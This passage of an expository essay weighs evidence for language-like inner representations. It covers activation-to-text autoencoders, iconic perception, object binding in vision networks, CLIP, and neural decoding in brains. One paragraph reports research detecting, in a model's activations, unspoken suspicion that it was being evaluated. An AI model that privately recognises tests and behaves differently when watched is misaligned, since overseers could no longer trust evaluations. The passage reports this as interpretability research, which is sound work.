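Chalmers says his programme does not require a language of thought. He also counts map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places, as attitudes in a broad sense, because they represent the world as being a certain way. So although a successful thought log would consist of sentences, the states they describe could have any format.

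### Turning activations into text

The method closest to a thought log so far is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It addresses a basic problem, explained in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Since nobody knows what an activation encodes, nobody can directly check a description of it. The researchers therefore test whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation:

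1. A copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector.
3. Training adjusts the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild the activation more accurately.

The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the method recovers:

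score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The score doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, and some early runs improved it with garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. The first step gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

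One of several checks on the descriptions used five tasks where the expected content of the activation was known, such as facts about the user that the text implies. On these tasks, the descriptions became more informative with training, though sometimes only slightly. On one task, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on the rhyme.

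The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was not consistent enough to identify the false ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

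Claims about a model's beliefs are even harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Descriptions expressed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it. They also expressed it in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. Since nobody can observe the belief itself, the researchers varied things that should affect it. The descriptions generally expressed suspicion less often when the tests were rewritten to look more realistic, and more or less often when the activations were pushed towards or away from the idea of being tested. This comes close to what Friedman and Duede ask for. It supports comparisons between settings, but finding suspicion in 20% of transcripts does not mean that the model is 20% confident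 it is being tested.

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer more than the activation contains. For example, it could guess "rabbit" from an activation that encodes only a carrot, a rhyme and a hungry animal. A linear probe is far less able to do this. The method may also miss information that the model cannot put into words.

### Does a description in sentences reveal sentences?

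The verbalizer writes sentences because it is a language model, and it would do so whatever format the activations had, so its output doesn't show that the activations are sentence-like. Suppose we trained the same pair of models on photographs, so that one described each photograph and the other redrew it from the description. Accurate copies would show that the descriptions captured what was in the photographs, but the photographs would still be grids of coloured dots. Probes don't show the format either. Their readings for an Othello board can be written as 64 sentences of the form "there is a black stone on e4" or drawn as a board equally well.

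Researchers testing natural language autoencoders worried that the two copies might develop a secret code, so they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the scores depend on what the descriptions mean. We can learn little about how the activation is organised from a description's wording or order, because very different texts are converted back into much the same vector.

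A good score does not guarantee that the description includes the structure of the sentence the model is reading. The rebuilt activations lack between 20% and 40% of the variation, and the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" could make up much less than that.

Editing a description could provide better evidence. We could swap the cats and dogs in a description of "cats chase dogs", rebuild the activation from the edited text, and see whether the model answers that the dogs are chasing. But even if this worked for every pair of animals, the reusable parts might belong to the reconstructor, which can already parse English and could have learned to produce an unrelated vector for each sentence. The tensor product fits of McCoy and colleagues are less open to this objection, because their formula contains no information about language and failed on a network built without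 reusable parts.

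## Pictures, maps and sentences in perception

A representation can have structure without being a sentence. A photograph of a dog chasing a cat has parts, and their arrangement matters, but no part stands for chasing the way the verb does in "the dog chases the cat". A probe that recovers "the dog is left of the cat" from a brain or a network might therefore be decoding something more like a picture or a map than a sentence.

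### Icons and maps

Philosophers call picture-like representations iconic. According to Quilty-Dunn's *Perceptual Pluralism*, each part of an icon typically stands for a part of the scene, down to some smallest part such as a pixel, and represents several properties at once. In a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt, the part showing the left side of the collar represents its shape, texture and shade together. In the sentence "Bob Dylan is wearing a checkered shirt", the word "checkered" gives only the pattern, and no part of the name "Bob Dylan" stands for a part of Dylan.

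In "the mug is red", we can replace the argument ("the mug") or the predicate ("is red") and keep the other. A picture of a red mug has no separate parts for the mug and its color, so making the mug blue means changing every part of the picture that shows the mug.

Maps fall between pictures and sentences. A red dot on a map marks a city and its position shows where the city is, but unlike a photograph, the dot doesn't show the city's colour or shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which maps also differ from sentences. A map can be cut up in many ways, none of which gives basic units like the words of a sentence. A map also never expresses just one proposition, since any map that puts Boston north of New York also puts New York south of Boston. The philosopher David Lewis concluded that someone who thought in maps would not have separate beliefs that we could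 count. Such a person would fail the test that Ramsey and colleagues set for their network, but for a different reason.

Maps and pictures can be systematic. Anyone who can draw Boston north of New York can draw the reverse, and Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, points out that a creature able to see a square above a triangle can also see a triangle above a square. This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since animals would be just as likely to be systematic if they used icons. Logical operators are a better test of whether representations are sentence-like. According to Block, nobody can see something as not blue, or as either blue or red, although anyone can think these things.

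Block thinks perception is iconic by nature and never has the form of a proposition. But he defines icons differently, by what he calls analog mirroring. As the scene changes by degrees, the representation changes by corresponding degrees, and relations among things in the scene have counterparts in the representation. He defines icons this way partly because some representations of quantity have no suitable parts. If a neuron's firing rate stands for a length of time, a rate of 50 pulses a second does not contain a rate of 17 as a part. Quilty-Dunn defends pluralism, the view that perception produces both icons and representations in the language-like format of thought.

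### Images in the mind

Psychologists first debated icons in the study of mental images. In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map, concentrate on one place and imagine a black dot travelling to another. People took longer when the places were further apart on the map. The researchers concluded that mental images have parts that correspond to parts of the map and preserve the distances between them. Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author, thought that descriptions could explain the result. People know, if only tacitly, that longer journeys take longer, and they may have reproduced the timing without having anything like a picture in their minds.

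Two other experiments are harder to explain this way. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people four dots, removed them, and a second later showed an arrow. People had to say whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. Nobody told them to imagine anything, but when the answer was yes, they took longer the further the arrow was from the dot. When the arrow came before the dots, distance made no difference.

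The other experiment relied on the fact that diagonal stripes blur sooner than vertical ones as we move away from them. Kosslyn and a colleague found the same difference, of the same size, when people only imagined backing away. People who read a description of the experiment could not predict the difference. Pylyshyn could reply that tacit knowledge is knowledge people can't report, but then it is hard to say what result would count against his explanation.

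Block applies his conclusions about imagery to perception, arguing that both use the same kind of representation but produce it in different ways. Quilty-Dunn accepts that both involve icons, and cites George Sperling's work on very brief memories. Sperling flashed rows of letters in front of people, such as three rows of four. They could name only three or four letters, but if a tone indicated one row just after the letters vanished, they could name almost all of that row. Since this worked for any row, they must have briefly stored nearly the whole display. An icon could do this easily, because a picture of twelve letters need not be larger than a picture of four, whereas a list needs an entry for each letter.

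### What follows an object around

The main evidence for sentence-like perception comes from what people remember about moving objects. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs showed people two identical shapes with a different letter in each. The letters vanished, the shapes moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. If it was a letter they had already seen, people recognised it faster when it appeared in the shape that had first contained it. Because the shapes were identical and had moved, neither appearance nor location explains the advantage. Kahneman and colleagues attributed it to object files, representations that stay with an object as it moves and collect information about it.

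In later experiments, people still had the advantage when "bread" returned as "BREAD", the word "apple" as a picture of an apple, or a picture of a telephone as the sound of ringing. A word and a picture have no shape in common, so Quilty-Dunn argues that the file must contain a symbol for apples that leaves out what they look like. People can also track about four moving objects among eight, even when the objects change colour or shape, and they often don't notice the changes. Quilty-Dunn infers that the file has one constituent for the object itself and others for its features, much as a sentence has an argument and predicates.

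Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez found that people can also forget an object's features separately. They showed people five coloured triangles and, after a 0.9-second gap, asked for the colour and orientation of one triangle. People often remembered one feature and not the other. If each part of an icon carries both features, we would expect people to remember or forget them together.

Block replies that this requirement is too strict for icons. In a companion experiment, people rarely remembered a rectangle's height without its width. Some pairs of properties stay together in perception, while others can be lost separately, even when the same representation carries them all, so for Block the loss of colour alone does not rule out an icon. This reply fits Block's definition, but it removes one of the simplest ways to tell an icon from a list.

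Block's stronger objection concerns timing. In the experiments with moving shapes, the letters or pictures are out of sight for a second or more before anything reappears, and the advantage can last for eight seconds. Block concludes that the experiments measure working memory, which keeps a few items available for reasoning. Block (2023), in *Perception is iconic, perceptual working memory is discursive*, describes such memories as remnants of icons in a "discursive" (language-like) "envelope", like a faded photograph with a written label. Quilty-Dunn's *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?* also assigns a language-like format to visual working memory, so the two agree about much of what happens after the object disappears, but they disagree about whether the labels are already there while someone is looking at it.

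People do track objects while looking at them. Block answers that a system can follow an object by how it uses a picture, without a separate symbol meaning "this one". A painting can be of the Empire State Building because of what the painter intended, although no part of the canvas points to it. This account is possible, but it means that tracking alone cannot show which format perception uses.

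Block also has positive evidence that perceiving objects involves icons. If a white bar tilted one way alternates with a bar tilted the other way, people see a single bar rotating through the angles in between. When the researchers changed the depth cues so that the bars no longer looked like separate objects, people saw movement but no rotation. A list with entries such as "bar, tilted left" would give no reason to expect the intermediate angles. Pluralists can accept this result, however, because perceiving objects could involve other formats as well as icons.

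Evidence against Block's view is harder to identify. He treats signs of an icon in working memory as evidence about perception, but he doesn't treat their absence that way, because the transfer to memory could have destroyed the icon. For example, infants crawl towards the bucket with more cracker in it, but only if neither bucket has more than three pieces. Block takes this as a sign of icons, while Quilty-Dunn points out that any format can record an amount. Block's reason for treating the two results differently is sound, because memory does lose detail, but it means that experiments with a delay can support his view and can hardly refute it.

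Other philosophers give icons a larger role. *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2022) treats object files as icons, and *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) argues that much of thinking also depends on icons.

### Which patches belong together

Researchers can look for object representations in artificial vision networks without relying on memory. A vision transformer has a separate vector for each patch of the image, so parts of its activations correspond to parts of the scene before it has learned anything. This makes it resemble an icon by design, just as a language model starts with a row of words. The vision transformer still has to learn which patches form an object.

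Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. An ordinary linear probe is unsuitable for this, for the same reason that it cannot detect the agreement error in "the dogs barks". Multiplication solves the problem. If one number in each patch's vector is 1 for a mug and −1 for a plate, multiplying the numbers for two patches gives 1 for the same object and −1 for different ones. The most successful probe therefore used a weighted sum of products:

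score = xᵀWy + b

Here x and y are the two patch vectors, and W and b are fitted parameters. Attention also begins by comparing vectors through products, so the network could in principle use the same signal.

| Network | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing patches | 76.3% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 82.9% |
| Trained on labelled photographs | 84.2% |
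| DINOv2-Large, trained to represent different views of an image consistently | 90.2% |

MAE is also a vision transformer, so the architecture alone does not explain the high scores. The probe also did better than one that assigned each patch to a type of object, such as "car", and then compared the types. In a test image with several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished individual cars fairly well, but the later layers increasingly grouped them.

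To test whether the information matters, Li and colleagues took the component of each patch that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained a final step that labels the patches. Its score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and its score for labelling regions by type from 44.1 to 39.2. The network also did worse at its original training task. The drops could reflect general damage, like that caused by the random deletions in BERT, but a second intervention makes this less likely. When the researchers moved each patch's component to the average for its object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0. They used human outlines to identify the objects, so the improvement shows that later steps can use the signal, but not that the network would have produced it. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between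 binding and performance on other tasks.

A single accuracy figure also hides a pattern in the errors. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that such probes are less reliable at recognising that two patches belong to the same object when the patches are further apart. For large objects in DINOv3, the average probability of "same object" was 0.74 for patches up to three steps apart and 0.50 for patches more than 22 steps apart. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same type, such as two chairs, than two objects of different types. Comparing the patches' overall similarity produced only about half that gap, so similar appearance does not fully explain it.

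An object file with one symbol for each object would link each object's patches equally well at any distance and would distinguish one chair from another. The signal Singal describes behaves more like local similarity within a picture, combined with some information about the type of object. This is evidence against an exact tag for each object in the layers tested. It is weaker evidence for an icon, because a network could also have tags spread unevenly across patches.

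### Red cubes and blue spheres

CLIP has to solve a harder version of the binding problem. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a single vector. The similarity between the two vectors is meant to measure how well the caption fits the image. CLIP often fails to tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere", which led earlier researchers to compare it to a bag of words. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) confirmed the failure in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. On three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 50–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

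They then examined each encoder separately, using linear probes to predict an attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube. The probes were right 95–99% of the time on images and 99–100% on text. Each encoder's output therefore contains the pairing, but comparing the two outputs doesn't reveal it. For example, suppose the image of a red cube and a blue sphere is encoded as (2, 1, 0), and the second number becomes −1 if the colours are swapped. The correct caption is encoded as (2, 0, 1) and the swapped one as (2, 0, −1). The image's dot product with both captions is 4, so they seem to fit equally well. If we move the third number of each caption into second place, the correct caption scores 5 and the swapped one 3.

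Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix to make this kind of correction to the text vectors, without changing either encoder. The share of correct choices rose to 94–97%. Training on swapped captions helped, but the matrix could not have separated two captions if the text encoder had given them the same vector. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark with real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%.

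One of their controls makes the probe results less clear-cut. They trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders should have scored close to the 12% or so expected from guessing, but they scored 66% on images and 85% on text. Some information about which attributes belong to which objects evidently survives even in a network that wasn't trained to record it, so CLIP's text encoder beats this control by much less than it beats guessing.

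The probes also don't show which format CLIP uses. Koishigarina and colleagues tested them on pairings left out of the fitting data. A probe for the colour of cubes cannot learn to answer "red" unless it has seen red cubes, so these pairings must have been new combinations of two coloured objects. CLIP could pass this test with an unrelated direction for each coloured shape, which is the visual version of "John-as-lover". McCoy and colleagues' missing-pairs test, with red cubes left out of the fit, would be more informative.

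### Telling an icon from a list

Even if CLIP passed that test, its code could be either an icon or a list of bound features, such as "cube: red, left; sphere: blue, right". A probe for the cube's colour would succeed on both. The two differ in what they can leave out. In *Visual Icons*, Quilty-Dunn says visual icons have some mandatory dimensions, whose values cannot repeat, and other dimensions that are optional and can repeat. In a photograph, for example, each location must occur exactly once, while the same red can occur in many places or nowhere. A list can include a red cube without its location.

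Researchers could test this by erasing an object's location from a network's activations and checking with new probes that it is gone. If the network could still match red to the cube and blue to the sphere, its code would bind features without representing their location, which an icon cannot do. If it could no longer match them, that would favour an icon, provided that erasing random directions did much less harm. This second result would be weaker evidence than the first, because a list could also fail the test if it used location to tell its entries apart.

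Changing a colour would give more direct evidence. Editing the cube's entry in a list should turn the whole cube blue, whatever its size, whereas the same edit to one patch of an icon should leave a blue spot on a red cube. In a vision transformer, researchers could replace the colour component at one patch and see whether later layers change the colour represented at the object's other patches. They would need to test large objects, because the signal that links distant patches is weak.

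As a scene gets more crowded, a list should fill up with the number of objects, and an icon with the amount of fine detail. The accuracy of probes on CLIP's image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Limitivists expect this kind of interference, but the result fits either format because adding objects to a scene usually adds detail and overlap as well.

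## Decoding perception and thought in the brain

The language of thought was a hypothesis about people, so testing it matters most in living brains, where it is also hardest to do. Neuroscientists call a probe a decoder. They fitted decoders to brain recordings years before anyone probed a language model, and ran into many of the same problems with much poorer data.

### From probe to decoder

In a typical experiment, a person lies in a scanner and looks at pictures or reads sentences. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after nearby neurons become active, and gives one value for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. A voxel two millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The researchers estimate one number per voxel for each picture or sentence, fit a weighted sum of these numbers to the labels, and test it on separate scanning runs, because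 measurements within a run share slow drifts that would make the test too easy. Electrodes give finer detail, but usually from only a few hundred neurons, in animals or in patients who have them implanted to treat epilepsy.

Someone who probes a network can read every activation exactly and gets the same values whenever they repeat the input, whereas a brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. Brain researchers also have no untrained copy of a person's brain to use as a control, so they mostly compare their results with those from shuffled labels. Since the dead salmon study, they have also taken more care to correct for the number of tests they run. Interventions are rare, but Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) passed small currents through clusters of face-preferring neurons in monkeys, which made the monkeys more likely to report a face in a noisy picture.

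Even a large recording can miss much of the information in a brain area. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analyses the responses of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in mice that viewed stripes tilted between 43° and 47°. The information that distinguished smaller angles from larger ones kept growing as the analysis included more neurons. A decoder that uses a few hundred neurons may therefore fail to find a distinction that the whole area encodes.

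### Untangling faces and chairs

In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues scanned six people's brains while showing them pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, along with meaningless images. They split each person's scans into two halves and tested whether a category's voxel pattern in one half was more like its own pattern in the other half than like a different category's. The same-category patterns were more alike in 96% of comparisons, and in 94% when the researchers left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared. The information about faces therefore extended well beyond the places that respond most to faces. The code is distributed across voxels, but each voxel averages over so many neurons that single neurons could still be quite specialised.

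Chou Hung and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Linear decoders that used about 100 recording sites could read an object's category and identity from as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity. Decoders fitted to objects at one position and size also worked at other positions and sizes.

James DiCarlo and David Cox (2007) describe the visual system's task as untangling. As a face turns, moves or changes size, the retina's responses to it trace a curved surface in the space of all possible responses. The surface for another face is folded around the first, so no weighted sum of the responses can tell the two faces apart. Each later stage flattens and separates the surfaces a little more, until a weighted sum can distinguish the faces. Alain and Bengio used probes to find the same kind of progress through the layers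 of an image classifier.

### How many dimensions a brain area uses

Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) asked how many independent directions such responses occupy. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice that viewed 2,800 natural images, each shown twice, and counted only variation that recurred in both showings. They then ranked the principal components by variance. The variance of the n-th component followed a power law:

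variance of component n ∝ n^−α, with α close to 1

If 1,000 components follow this law with α = 1, the first 10 account for 39% of the variance, the next 90 for 30%, and the last 900 for 31%. If α were 2, the first 10 would account for 94%, and a researcher could ignore the rest.

Stringer and colleagues argue that the variance could hardly fall more slowly without making the code erratic. Roughly, if the images vary in d independent ways, component n changes at a rate of about n^(1/d) as the image changes. Its contribution to the population's squared sensitivity is then about n^(2/d) × n^−α, and these contributions have a finite sum only if

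α > 1 + 2/d

Natural images vary in a great many ways, so the limit is just above 1. Below that limit, a tiny change in the image could alter the response completely. The mouse's visual cortex seems to use nearly as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. When the researchers showed the mice images with fewer dimensions, the variance fell faster, as the formula predicts.

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques too, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* extends the idea to people and challenges the view that each stage of vision discards dimensions until only those that guide behaviour remain. Untangling doesn't require discarding dimensions, because a weighted sum can read an object's identity from a space that also represents many other things.

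High-dimensional responses also make decoding less impressive. If the responses to 240 sentences are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the measurements will separate any half of the sentences from the other half, even if the split is arbitrary. Decoding is then evidence only if it succeeds on stimuli that were left out of the fit.

### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Some of these dimensions come from neurons that respond to combinations. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen and in what order. Many neurons responded to combinations of object, position and task type in ways that were not simply the sum of their responses to each. Even after the researchers removed each neuron's overall preference for one aspect of the task, a decoder could recover that aspect from the population's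 activity.

The earlier example of agreement errors shows why such neurons are useful. With two yes-or-no variables, there are four conditions and 16 ways to divide them into two groups. If every neuron responds to one variable or to a weighted sum of both, the four responses lie in a plane, and a linear classifier can make 14 of the 16 divisions, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding a neuron that fires only when both variables are true moves one response out of the plane, which makes all 16 divisions possible. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

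Animals seem to rely on this. In Rigotti and colleagues' data, dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that had to combine two cues to know which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. This is only a correlation, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the error and the weaker code.

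Mixed selectivity makes it harder to find inner words with a simple search. A neuron that fires only for one object in one position resembles "John-as-lover", which shares no part with "John-as-beloved". A linear reader could learn anything from a code made entirely of such neurons, but what it learned about one combination would not carry over to others.

### Decoders that carry over

Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020) devised a test for this called cross-condition generalisation. They trained monkeys on a task in which each picture called for a certain action and led either to a reward or to none. These rules reversed from time to time without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden context. The researchers fitted a decoder for one variable, such as reward, on some of the conditions and tested it on conditions left out of the fit.

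Suppose there are two contexts, and each of the four combinations of context and reward has its own neuron. A decoder fitted to all four combinations identifies reward perfectly. If it is fitted only to the first context, it performs at chance in the second, because the two neurons it relies on are silent there. Now suppose instead that one neuron fires for reward and another for the second context. A decoder fitted in the first context relies on the reward neuron, so it works just as well in the second. An ordinary decoding score would be the same for both codes. The missing-pairs test of McCoy and colleagues uses the same logic.

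In the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, decoders for several variables did carry over to new conditions. Linear decoders could also read many arbitrary combinations of conditions from the same responses, so the code was both abstract and high-dimensional. The second code can have both properties if it gains a neuron that fires at 0.3 when both variables are true. The decoder for reward is unaffected, and a decoder with weights (1, 1, −6.7) can now read exclusive-or. Because the new neuron's response is small, its weight must be large, which also amplifies its noise.

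A similar result comes from monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that prefrontal neurons first encoded the numbers along with details such as their order. They then encoded the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers, and a decoder for the decision worked on new pairs of numbers.

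A language of thought needs reusable variables like these, but a map or a list of features could contain them too. They do not show whether the brain records who did what to whom.

### Who chased whom

Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene looked for such a record in 2015. They found that activity patterns in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, above and behind the ear, differed between sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". In a second experiment, one part of this region carried information about who acted, and a neighbouring part about who was acted on. Both codes generalized across verbs. This resembles the row of lamp panels, where each position in the sentence has its own panel.

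Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, asked how general these roles are. A broad role, such as woman-as-agent, is the same for every verb, while a narrow role, such as woman-as-chaser, belongs to one verb. They scanned 55 people reading 240 sentences made from six nouns and eight verbs, and analysed the data from 48 of those people. Unlike a decoder, their encoding model predicted brain responses from sentences, using a weighted sum of the sentence's parts to predict each voxel's response. They fitted the weights to 200 sentences and tested whether the predictions for the other 40 were closer to the responses to those sentences than to the responses to different ones.

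The left mid-superior temporal cortex used broad roles, while an area of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, used narrow ones. Part of the hippocampus gave dissimilar responses to sentences that shared a narrow role. On trials where the narrow-role model worked well in the hippocampus, it tended to work badly in the prefrontal area. Frankland and Greene suggest that the hippocampus keeps similar events apart so that they don't get confused in memory.

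The broad-role model has separate, unrelated entries for moose-as-agent and moose-as-patient. Although the test sentences were new, nearly every such pairing of noun and role must have appeared in the 200 sentences used to fit the model. The model's success therefore shows that the brain reuses moose-as-agent across verbs, but leaves open whether moose-as-agent shares anything with moose-as-patient. To test this, researchers would have to leave the moose out of one role when fitting the model and predict it from the other role, which is difficult if the two roles occupy different tissue.

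Other findings make it less likely that the brain generally uses separate regions for agent and patient. Anderson (2018) found that the same left temporal, parietal and frontal regions encode word meanings in every grammatical position tested. *Decoding words during sentence production* used electrodes on the surface of the brain while participants spoke. Different parts of the frontal lobe encoded subjects and objects in passive sentences, but there was no sign of this in active sentences, although participants had produced about three times as many of them.

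Brain damage is the closest equivalent to an erasure experiment in people. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* describes 33 stroke patients who understood single words normally but made mistakes about grammar or about who did what. Mistakes about who did what were associated with damage to several left temporal and parietal areas. After the researchers controlled for differences in short-term memory, the association disappeared for one of these areas, the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, which is close to the region that Frankland and Greene studied. A stroke destroys far more than one code, so the study cannot show which code the patients had lost.

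### Roles in single neurons

Recordings from single human neurons show brain activity in finer detail than scans do. Belanger, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding of Grammatical Case in Human Hippocampus*, analysed several hundred neurons in people listening to stories. Grammatical case marks a word's role in a sentence, as in "he" and "him". A change of case shifted the activity of the whole population in a consistent direction, even after the researchers controlled for word order, how animate the word's referent was, and other properties that predict case. The shift was similar for nouns and pronouns.

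We would expect a constant shift if the brain adds a tag to the word's own code, as language models seem to do when they pair people with countries. As with tokens, tags would be enough only if each word had its own place or moment. But Belanger and colleagues also found that differently marked forms occupied partly separate subspaces. Adding a single tag would leave the differences between words unchanged, so the hippocampus may do more than that. A tensor product would produce partly separate subspaces, because it multiplies the word by its role and so moves the differences between words into new directions.

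Jing Cai and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex of eight patients during ordinary conversation, as described in NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026). They used language models to relate the activity to what the patients said. Activity just before a patient spoke predicted many properties of the coming words. Some neurons reflected the meanings and roles of particular words, and others reflected how phrases were grouped into sentences.

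There is also evidence for the words themselves. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), cells that responded to a particular noun fired again when a pronoun referred back to it. A code that recurs under a different word is a good candidate for a constituent. Such cells also seem to respond the same way whatever the context. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* used two stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the neurons that responded to that person or place did so equally in both. Fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a person or place only in a particular story. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate groups of neurons for item and context work together during memory tasks. This separation is nearly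 the opposite of the mixtures in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, and much closer to role-filler independence.

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, draw the opposite lesson from research on language and the brain. They argue that brains and language models both encode every kind of linguistic structure in one high-dimensional space, learned from the statistics of use, and that theories of symbols and rules cannot explain this. They note that fillers cannot be freely swapped, since "Tyler loves pancakes" is normal and "pancakes love Tyler" is not. But anyone who finds the second sentence odd has understood it, and systematicity requires only that they can understand it. The tensor products in GPT-OSS show that a population code can contain symbol structure, so the distribution of language over many neurons is not evidence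 against inner sentences.

### Why decoding is weak evidence

Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption behind much of this research that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A decoder has access to labels, and to combinations of voxels that may never reach any other part of the brain. A linear decoder resembles neurons in that they also take something like weighted sums, but its success shows at most that the brain could use the information. They propose linking decoding to behaviour. For instance, if people use the decoded information to classify pictures, they should take longer on those whose patterns lie close to the decoder's boundary. The error trials in monkeys and mice provide this kind of evidence, but most of the findings on sentence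 roles still lack it.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues (2014) showed that a decoder's weights can also be misleading about where a signal is. Suppose one voxel contains a signal plus noise, s + n, and a second contains only the same noise, n. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second voxel's activity from the first removes the noise. A map of these weights would make both voxels look equally important, although the second contains no signal.

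Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data corrects them. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, the two voxels have variances of 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected values are 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for the first voxel and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for the second. Encoding models such as Frankland and Greene's do not need this correction because they predict each voxel separately, but they still cannot show that the rest of the brain uses the information in a voxel.

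### Can neurons run a language of thought?

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that some brain states represent in a language-like way and that the brain computes with them. The evidence is that people speak, that many think in inner speech, and that some thoughts involve features, such as grammatical tense, that are not known to exist outside natural language. He rejects the classical version of the language of thought hypothesis, defended by Fodor, in which the inner sentences are strings of digits. A digit is a state that belongs wholly to one of a limited number of types and has a definite place in a sequence.

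Fodor and Pylyshyn held that neuroscience could reveal only how the brain implements its symbols. Piccinini replies that this overlooks the computational architecture, a level between the algorithm and the physical material. A digital computer needs processors, addressable memory, and circuits that synchronize them, whether these are made of vacuum tubes or silicon. If the brain has nothing that does these jobs, it cannot run algorithms that depend on them.

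Piccinini then argues that the brain has no classical language of thought. The relevant properties of a neuron's spikes are their rate and timing, which vary by degrees, and no clock divides the spikes into a sequence. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modeled spikes as digits in 1943 because each spike is all-or-none. The same connections between neurons process information, store it and change with learning, whereas a classical machine keeps processing and memory apart. RNA inside neurons has a digital structure, and some researchers have suggested that it stores symbols, but spikes would have to transmit its contents for them to affect thought or action. Piccinini concludes that the brain has at most a nonclassical language of thought, with language-like structure at a coarse grain that is built on graded codes.

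Two reviewers of the paper reply that graded neurons could together behave like a digital machine, as one kind of computer can run a virtual copy of another. Piccinini answers that a virtual machine is a program stored in a digital memory, so the objection assumes the architecture in dispute. That is true of virtual machines in the engineer's sense, but the reviewers' point requires only that large groups of neurons settle into discrete states and move between them by rule, which they could do without a stored program. Piccinini's better answer is that this would require very precise placement and timing of the parts, and that nobody has found either in the brain.

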